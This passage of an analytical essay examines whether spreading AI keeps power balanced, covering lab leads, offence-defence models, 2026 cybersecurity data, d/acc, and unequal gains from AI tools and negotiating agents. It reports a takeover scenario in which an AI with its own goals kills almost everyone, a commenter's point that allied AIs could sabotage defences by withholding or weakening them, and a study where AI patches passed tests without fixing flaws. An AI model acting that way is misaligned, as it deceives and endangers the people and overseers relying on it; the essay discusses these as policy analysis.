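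Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. When people run an open model privately, its developer gets no such feedback, so the privacy that protects them also makes the models they rely on improve more slowly.

Secrecy may matter more as algorithms become more important. The research organisation METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

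The leaders' computing power also helps them find new methods, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If two companies have equally good staff but one has ten times the computing power, it makes progress 2.8 times as fast. The other would need 6.6 times as much labour to keep up. When AI does the research, computing power supplies the labour too, so better hiring can no longer offset the advantage. A company with ten times as much of both makes progress ten times as fast.

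Some discoveries are also worth more to whoever has more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A leader could publish such a technique and still gain more from it than any follower.

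All the measured lags exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and followers can't distil a model they can't use. If a company with a three-month public lead had also kept its best model to itself for three months, the real lag would be six months. With sixfold growth a year, that would widen the gap from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold, and with sixfold growth a month, from 216-fold to more than 46,000-fold.

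## Can defence keep up with attack when everyone has AI?

People whose AI trails the leader's by several months may still be safe if defending costs much less than attacking. If attacking costs less, even people with identical AI can't protect themselves from one another. The offence-defence balance expresses this comparison as the amount a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. For example, if an army needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, a country can hold off a neighbour that spends twice as much as it does.

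Buterin's d/acc is a programme for shifting the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects everyone to fight everyone until the strongest rules.

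The programme has four areas. Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working under attack, such as solar panels and batteries that let a town run without the national grid. Biodefence means air filters, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make. Cyberdefence means software and hardware that are hard to break into. Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where reasonable people may not agree on who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post if people who usually disagree approve of it.

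Buterin's models for easy defence are Switzerland and Zomia, which were both protected by mountains. Zomia is the highlands of South-East Asia, where people long lived outside the control of any state. He contrasts these places with the castles of medieval lords, which were excellent defences but too expensive for most people. Easy defence therefore protects ordinary people only if they can afford it.

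A partial shift towards defence might even do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a little spending deters attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. But the model counts costs to states, so it may miss the harm to people who live under a conqueror after a quick defeat.

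### Many weak attackers or one strong one

People often confuse two dangers when they argue about AI and defence. One is that a great many people will each become able to do serious harm. The other is that a single attacker will become much stronger than any of its targets.

Suppose one person in a million would use AI to attack strangers. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is 8,300 attackers, and defences that stopped 99.9% of them would let about eight through. Societies can withstand eight successful frauds, but perhaps not eight engineered pandemics. Societies that fear such attackers are tempted to centralise control by giving the police more surveillance powers or letting only licensed organisations use the best AI.

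A single strong attacker, such as a government that has turned on its citizens, can defeat its targets one at a time. Giving every household a slightly better lock doesn't help much against an organisation that can break them all. People need to pool their defences, or find a defence that works however much the attacker spends.

A police force able to stop thousands of lone attackers could itself become the strong attacker, so protection against one danger can worsen the other. Buterin similarly argues that worlds that favour attack face both a constant risk of catastrophe and a risk that somebody will pose as a protector and stay in charge permanently.

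Some defences work against both criminals and governments. Clean indoor air slows the spread of a disease no matter who released it, and software without flaws resists governments as well as thieves. Other defences work only against weaker attackers. A bank's fraud filter may stop swindlers, but it can't stop a government from ordering the bank to freeze an account. So defenders who can cope with ordinary criminals may still be unable to resist a state.

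### What happens when both sides get stronger

Giving everyone better AI is a little like doubling what both sides spend on a conflict. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that this kind of increase can shift the balance between attack and defence. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a border has ten crossings. At most 1,000 soldiers from each side can fight at any one crossing, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defending army doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly, while the attacking army concentrates its soldiers.

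With 1,000 soldiers on each side, each crossing has only 100 defenders. The attackers all go to the same one, lose 200 soldiers and get 800 through. With 2,000 on each side, they attack two crossings and get 1,200 through. But with 5,000 on each side, each crossing has 500 defenders, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who can fit there, so nobody gets through. The attackers had been exploiting gaps that the defending army eventually became large enough to close.

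Software has gaps of its own. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about but the software's developers and users don't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of zero-days attackers can expect to have is

S = A × (N − D) / N

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10 at random, the attackers can expect to have nine that the defenders missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to nine if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds all 100.

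In the model, attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use the same AI. The model also leaves out new flaws, but programmers and their AI tools keep writing new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than that code introduces them.

Defence doesn't always catch up eventually, either. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through if ten come, and ten get through if 100 come. As both sides spend more, the attacker keeps gaining unless the ship can surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is practical. They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result for software is no reason to expect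 the same in biology.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

AI has quickly become good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85% in 2026.

The public catalogue of known flaws has grown to match. It gained 48,150 entries in 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching.

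Large software companies have been fixing flaws at a similar pace. Microsoft issued more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, exceeding its previous record for a whole year, which was 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It issued 1,093 more in November, taking the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. In both October and November, Microsoft knew of only one flaw that attackers were already using.

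VulnCheck has found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. If the share holds, doubling the number of catalogued flaws would also double the number that attackers exploit.

Google's figures also show attackers exploiting more flaws, though Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a much narrower count than VulnCheck's. According to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), which summarises the results, attackers began exploiting an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11. If the total includes zero-days, as seems likely, exploitation of already known flaws rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Attackers seem to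 be gaining most from flaws that defenders know about but haven't yet dealt with.

Attackers also use AI to write their attacks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google also found the flaw and may have prevented this. A VulnCheck researcher said in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that, for now, AI helps people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

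### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Finding a flaw in software is only the first step in removing it. Somebody has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a fix that removes the cause without breaking anything else, test it, and release it. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install the fix. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and one machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

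AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than the steps that follow. By October 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find over 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

The company publishes a ledger of what it finds in open-source projects, many of which rely on a few volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the ledger's 8 September and 2 November versions. Findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217.

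Those figures make defenders look slower than they are. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger is probably out of date. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic's staff had not checked most of the findings, so volunteers can't be blamed for all of the delay.

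Some of the findings are also unimportant, and somebody has to read the bad reports as carefully as the good ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They rejected 19, rated six low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the security company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

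Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, so its predictions change if fixes are slow. The last column of the table uses the same formula but assumes defenders can fix at most 30 of the 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix at most 30 |
|---|---|---|
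| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 90 | 9 | 63 |

Better AI eventually makes everyone safer if defenders can fix any number of flaws, but with a limit of 30 fixes, every improvement in finding flaws helps attackers, and defence never catches up. The limit of 30 is invented, and real defenders would fix the most dangerous flaws first. Still, the comparison suggests that in cybersecurity, whether spreading AI keeps power balanced depends more on how fast people can repair software than on who has the best AI for finding flaws.

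In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin predicts that developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in their code, or prove mathematically that there are none, before they release it. Attackers would then have few flaws to find. He concedes that people will probably keep tolerating flaws in unimportant software so that they can have more of it, but he expects them to be stricter about software that keeps them alive. That is a reasonable hope for new software, but hospitals and power stations also run old software that somebody will have to replace.

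### Billions of players

Critics of wide access worry most about biology, where the evidence is thinnest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial didn't test any model released since then.

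David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, rejects the idea that good users will cancel out bad ones. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he compares Zuckerberg's plan to giving all 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones shoot straighter. Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how two nuclear powers could deter each other, and Wroe sees no reason to expect that billions of players would reach a stable balance. Even if they eventually did, cyberattacks along the way could do permanent damage. He also finds it telling that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats.

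The comparison with guns understates the potential of cyberdefence, because one person who finds a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who installs the fix, and gun ownership offers no similar shared protection. The comparison is fairer where no shared fix exists. Deterrence does get harder as the number of players grows, since a victim has to know whom to retaliate against. Wroe's worry about the transition also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, in which attackers gain before defenders do.

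Wroe wants elected governments to regulate the release of the best AI so that defenders can keep pace with attackers at each stage. He doesn't want a few governments and companies to keep it for themselves.

### Who would supply the defences?

In July 2025, Buterin and Kokotajlo argued about the case of a single strong attacker. In one ending of AI 2027, a superhuman AI with its own goals kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasoned that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

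He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they were infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The numbers are rough guesses, but he doesn't think defence has to work perfectly. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

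His answer to manipulation is similar. People facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would have their own AI, running on their own devices and loyal to them, to point out how the other AI was manipulating them. This helper could be useful even if it were somewhat weaker than the persuader.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the scenario has a loyal AI, because no one has worked out how to make one. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that the defences would all come from AI, and that the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Kokotajlo added that a rival with trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

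Davidson thought people might notice. They could ask both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. He also expected a six-month lead to matter less if the physical work took years, as in the argument about economic growth.

Kokotajlo doubted that a missing project would persuade enough people that anything was wrong, because companies often neglect good ideas and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is sinister. But when another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that pressure from a developer's entire staff would have a substantial effect, Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different.

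The critics are right about the scenario as written, since a few allied AIs supply everything in it. Their argument also works if no AI has goals of its own, because a company that sold everyone their security software could leave a weakness in it, or a government could order the company to do so. Buterin's defences therefore depend on several independent suppliers that are not too far apart in capability. He also argues that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes blanket opposition to open models riskier, and said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

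Even independent suppliers may not build defences in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superhuman AI, asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of delusions caused by other AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Companies could have tried, so the second-best AI may be capable of defending people without anyone using it that way.

### Watch everyone or protect everyone?

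The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. Somebody among billions of people would have used one, and nobody could have erased the knowledge of how to make them.

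Bostrom argues that a civilisation in that position could survive only by becoming much better at policing individuals before they act and at governing states globally. He imagines, for example, that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to interpret, and he recognises that such a system could serve a despot. He doesn't claim to know that a black ball exists, but he argues that if one does, a world that leaves people unsupervised won't survive drawing it.

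Spreading the technology evenly doesn't protect people from a black ball, because having the same weapon doesn't help victims defend themselves. A defender of wide access therefore has to show either that AI won't produce such a technology or that people can build a defence against it.

Buterin argues that defence can keep up. He wants societies to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers. He thinks universal surveillance is unworkable unless one power dominates the world, and that a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it on the people it was meant to protect. He also warns that a central authority may make mistakes that nobody can correct, and cites the World Health Organization, which for years didn't acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

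Kokotajlo replied that armour isn't always available. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they can't feasibly make everybody impossible to kill. He would prefer armour where it works and would decide case by case.

That seems right, and Buterin's own proposals leave some room for central power. If milder rules failed, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. In one version, every industrial AI chip would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer devices would be exempt. This kind of central control would be much harder to use for domination than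 a camera on every person.

### Giving defenders access first

A developer can try to help defenders without helping attackers by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their strongest hacking tools. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose defenders have time to fix 70 before attackers get the same AI. If attackers then find 90 of the 100, they can use only 27, compared with 63 if defenders had fixed 30.

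But how much a head start helps depends on how much software people fix during it. Open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six or seven months, so defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar. Judging by Microsoft, large companies can fix a great deal in that time, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software may not be able to.

The arrangement also brings back the privileged access that the diffusion reply was meant to avoid. A tool that finds flaws works as well on other people's software as on one's own. Giving more people access makes this less unfair. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged two of its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October 2026. But the company still decides who belongs in each tier.

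Sharing the results instead of the tool avoids some of the problem. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. A project gets a list of its own flaws without gaining the ability to attack anyone else, and everyone who installs the fixes benefits, including people Anthropic would never have approved as partners. But the company also accumulates a list of thousands of unfixed flaws, which a thief or a government with legal power over the company could use.

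Defender-first access therefore helps most against large numbers of weak attackers, who have to wait while others repair the software. It does little to protect people from a single strong attacker, because governments and the largest technology companies are among the most likely to get a new model early, and they are the organisations ordinary people would find hardest to resist.

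## Do people gain equally from the same AI tools?

People with equal access to AI can still gain unequally because some use it more skilfully, some can afford stronger AI or more of it, and some own things that AI makes more valuable. The organisations that get new models first also tend to have the most money, data and expert staff, so they would have an advantage even if everybody got the same model on the same day. Training and better software can reduce differences in skill but do little about differences in wealth.

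### When weaker workers gain most

Most early experiments found that AI narrowed the gap between people doing the same job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer was introducing an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced improved very little.

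Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies of this kind. AI narrowed the gap in seven, including studies of legal work, coding and consulting, and widened it in the other three, which covered investment analysis, debating and entrepreneurship.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a study in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, reports no significant average effect from a business assistant built on GPT-4. But businesses that had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones picked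 out advice that suited their circumstances.

Those models are now several generations old. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment conducted in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

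People with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) without AI, but by only 0.139 with it. The gap shrank because the less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations from using AI, while the more educated group gained 0.834.

Everyone then answered further questions without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had not relied on it entirely. But they scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated users. They had nearly matched those users partly because they had the assistant, so a provider that withdrew it would hurt them most.

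### Answers and judgement

The documents in the Argentine experiment contained everything people needed to solve the problem, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which advice to act on, with no right answer. People who could not have produced a good answer themselves gain the most when AI supplies one, but if it offers ten plausible suggestions, it is most useful to those who can tell which are good.

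*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the first case as AI adding a fixed amount to everyone's output, which is a bigger proportional gain for weaker workers. For tasks beyond the AI's competence, it cites a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and others in which more skilled consultants benefited more, as if AI had multiplied their existing skill.

The effect can also reverse as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers' model, a job combines several tasks, and workers hand a task to AI once AI does it better than they can. Suppose a job consists of drafting and judgement, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their two skill scores. The stronger worker scores 4 in drafting and 9 in judgement, and the weaker worker scores 1 and 4. The AI can only draft.

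| AI's drafting skill | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

At first the AI helps only the weaker worker, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, they differ only in judgement, and every further improvement in drafting widens the gap. But the stronger worker's output stays at 1.5 times the weaker one's, so the widening gap would matter only in contests decided by the difference between two sides rather than their ratio. If the AI also reached 100 for judgement, the two workers would be equal, but an employer might no longer need either of them.

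Agents do more of the drafting than earlier tools did, and several studies suggest that they favour experienced users. Suproteem Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to a coding agent with eight that didn't. According to RDEL's summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, weekly completed code changes rose by 39%, and developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions. LeadDev adds that experienced developers more often asked the agent to plan or explain instead of writing code straight away.

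Accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean gaining more from it, but other evidence also suggests that experienced developers benefit more. A 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and others, cited by Cruces and colleagues, found that gains were concentrated among experienced developers, with little benefit for those early in their careers. Feng and Yun (2026) found that senior developers kept control by giving agents detailed instructions, while novices alternated between relying on agents too much and avoiding them.

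Experience with AI itself also affects how much people gain from it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude are substantially more successful than newcomers. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), skilled users pushed back on what the AI gave them and refined it, while unskilled users tended to accept it.

People who are already privileged are not necessarily better at using AI tools. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. The ability to draw out, filter and check the model's answers predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that ability gained little or even did worse. Giving people maps of the main concepts narrowed the spread of results, so better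 design can make up for some differences in skill.

### When unequal agents bargain

A person who hands a whole negotiation to an agent needs less skill but depends more on how good the agent is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who had real belongings to sell and $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes. An agent then bought and sold on their behalf without consulting them again, so the study tested autonomous AI more than augmentation.

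The company ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

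People whose agents got them worse deals didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth paying for, and the participants were its own staff, who aren't typical shoppers. Even so, the result weakens the case that competition between providers will protect users, because people who can't tell that their agent is getting them worse deals have no reason to replace it.

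An earlier simulation with older models found smaller losses for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. When the other side had a strong agent, buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more, or $8,000 on a $400,000 house, and sellers with weak agents received about 9.5% less.

A stronger model doesn't always negotiate a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within one company's range, the better model usually got the larger share. This pattern did not hold between companies, and Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its rivals' best models. Model quality mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. These made up 19.2% of negotiations between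 the weakest models, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. A person who approved each deal, or even a simple automatic check, could catch most of these mistakes.

Patience had the strongest influence on who got what in Liang and Xu's experiment. What the instructions said about the cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. Anyone can tell an agent to act as if it has plenty of time, but even a better agent can only imitate the bargaining power that comes from having savings, not replace it. If the other side calls the bluff, a tenant who must move out by Friday is in trouble, while a landlord with forty other flats will barely notice.

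The evidence conflicts on whether the user's instructions matter more than the model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to haggle aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the opposite when people wrote instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota. Better models made little difference, while participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results. Outcomes also varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves.

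The difference may come from who wrote the instructions. Imas and colleagues asked participants to write a full "strategic playbook", which they could test and revise, whereas Project Deal turned a short interview into instructions. Software that asks good questions could therefore reduce the advantage of skilled users, but people who can pay for a better model would keep theirs.

### Cheap assistants can still help

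Many everyday uses of AI are less zero-sum than haggling over a price, where one side gains roughly what the other loses. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which sellers hid fees in the small print and half of the 200 renters had an AI assistant. Assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers kept their prices and fees unchanged. After sellers adapted, users still saved $8.70 per day, partly because the assistants made sure they got a car.

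Renters without assistants paid only about $0.40 more a day, too little to distinguish from no change. Economic theory had suggested they would pay more, since sellers who lost fees from some customers would raise the daily rate for everyone. Sellers did raise the rate, but they also cut the fees.

The assistants ran on a 27-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, and worked almost as well when they could only give advice. Before the market opened, Huang and Xiao measured how often renters cancelled an unwanted extra in time. Renters did so in 36% of cases without an assistant, 93% with one that could only advise, and 97% with one that could cancel for them. This is encouraging for augmentation, but the renters were also played by language models, and they read contracts far more often than real people do. The sellers' models were about the same size as the assistants',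 so the simulation doesn't show how a laptop model would fare against a seller with frontier AI.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal AI agents could help the rich dominate the poor, but argues that agents could also weaken the considerable power online platforms already have over their users.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that, across more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, more capable agents both increased the total gains and took more from weaker opponents. The size of the imbalance depended on the game, and it was smaller when agents bargained over treaties than when they divided up items.

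### Who can buy more AI

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Having an agent available isn't enough if a person can't afford it or it works badly in their language.

Basic access to AI tools is spreading quickly. Sharp and colleagues point to ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, where its plain-language interface has helped it spread far faster than earlier, more technical AI tools. But the gap between countries can widen even when use grows faster in poorer ones. If use rises from 5% to 20% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 60% in a rich one, it quadruples in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap grows from 25 percentage points to 40. User counts also don't show whether people have a free chatbot or a hundred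 agents running overnight.

Given the same access, weaker workers may use AI tools more. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a usage rate of 39.3% among the lowest-rated fifth of customer-support workers and 18.3% among the highest-rated. In Kenya, where an AI assistant cost a few dollars per person to provide, price wasn't the main obstacle. It was much harder to give people the judgement to use the assistant's advice.

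Price matters more for people who want to use a lot of AI. Zuckerberg says Meta's planned auction of extra computing power will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects, as Brandtzaeg does, that an auction measures what people can pay. A company training an advertising system could outbid a researcher working on a rare disease.

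Suppose a tenant fighting eviction bids $200, half her savings, for an evening's computing, and a retailer bids $300 to polish some adverts. The retailer wins, although losing the auction would have had almost no effect on it, and the tenant might now lose her home. When one bidder has so much less money than the other, the higher bid is weak evidence of who needs the computing more.

A fixed price has the same flaw, because richer customers can buy more at any price. An auction might even help poorer users who can wait until demand is low. The quality of the free service protects poorer users most. Zhang and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its bargaining, so free users may lose little in a negotiation if they get the same model as paying customers but less computing time. If they get a weaker model, Project Deal suggests they could lose something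 on every purchase without realising it.

The number of agents matters more when a task benefits from trying many approaches at once, such as searching thousands of documents for a legal argument. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, especially the hardest ones. The benefit drops sharply when the agents are too alike, so a hundred copies of one model may achieve much less than a hundred times what one copy can.

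### When everyone improves and the gap in power grows

Doing a task better doesn't necessarily lead to better results. MIT Sloan reports on a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which AI tools, including the latest agents, raised coding activity by 180% without a matching rise in finished products. When AI makes one requirement for success easier to meet, the others limit what people can achieve, so those who already meet them gain most.

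Data is one advantage that lets some people gain more than others from the same AI tools. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant company uses private data to build better agents, which attract more customers, who supply more data. Public office is another advantage. AI can help any citizen draft a flawless application for a building permit, but only an official can grant the permit, and an official with AI can use that power in many more cases.

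Reputation may also become more valuable. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a competition in which AI does the routine work for everybody. Once AI is good enough, strong and weak candidates produce work of the same standard, and employers can't tell them apart. Qiu and colleagues recommend tests that require original thinking. An employer in a hurry might instead rely on degrees from famous universities and personal recommendations, which would help people who already have them.

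AI also makes some advantages less valuable. Being unable to afford a consultant matters less if a chatbot gives similar advice, and cheap agents may let a small company do work that used to require a large staff. In the Argentine results, formal education also became less of an advantage, at least for one task. AI can supply others with expertise but not with land, data or legal authority, so the balance of power depends partly on which of these the powerful owe their position to.

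The customer-support study shows how an AI tool can make performance more equal without making power more equal. The assistant narrowed the performance gap between novices and experienced workers. But experienced workers could once threaten to leave and take years of know-how with them. If the assistant passes much of that know-how on to new recruits, the company loses less when an experienced worker leaves. The study didn't measure bargaining power, but the employer may well have gained more of it than either group of workers.

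The same can happen in politics. Suppose a property developer and a local resident both send comments to town councils, and a person's influence is the quality of each comment multiplied by the number they send. These figures are invented:

| | Quality before AI | Comments a year before AI | Influence before AI | Quality with AI | Comments a year with AI | Influence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
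| Resident | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Developer | 8 | 20 | 160 | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |

The resident now writes as well as the developer and has more than four times as much influence as before. But the developer has the money and land to pursue ten times as many projects, so it now has 100 times the resident's influence, up from 40 times. Researchers who scored only the quality of their writing would conclude that AI had made them equal.

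A council could limit this by giving less weight to the number of comments and more to the number of residents who support each one. Elections already count each voter once, so AI may help the developer win votes but can't let the developer cast more than one.

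## Can many separate AI users match one AI-staffed organisation?

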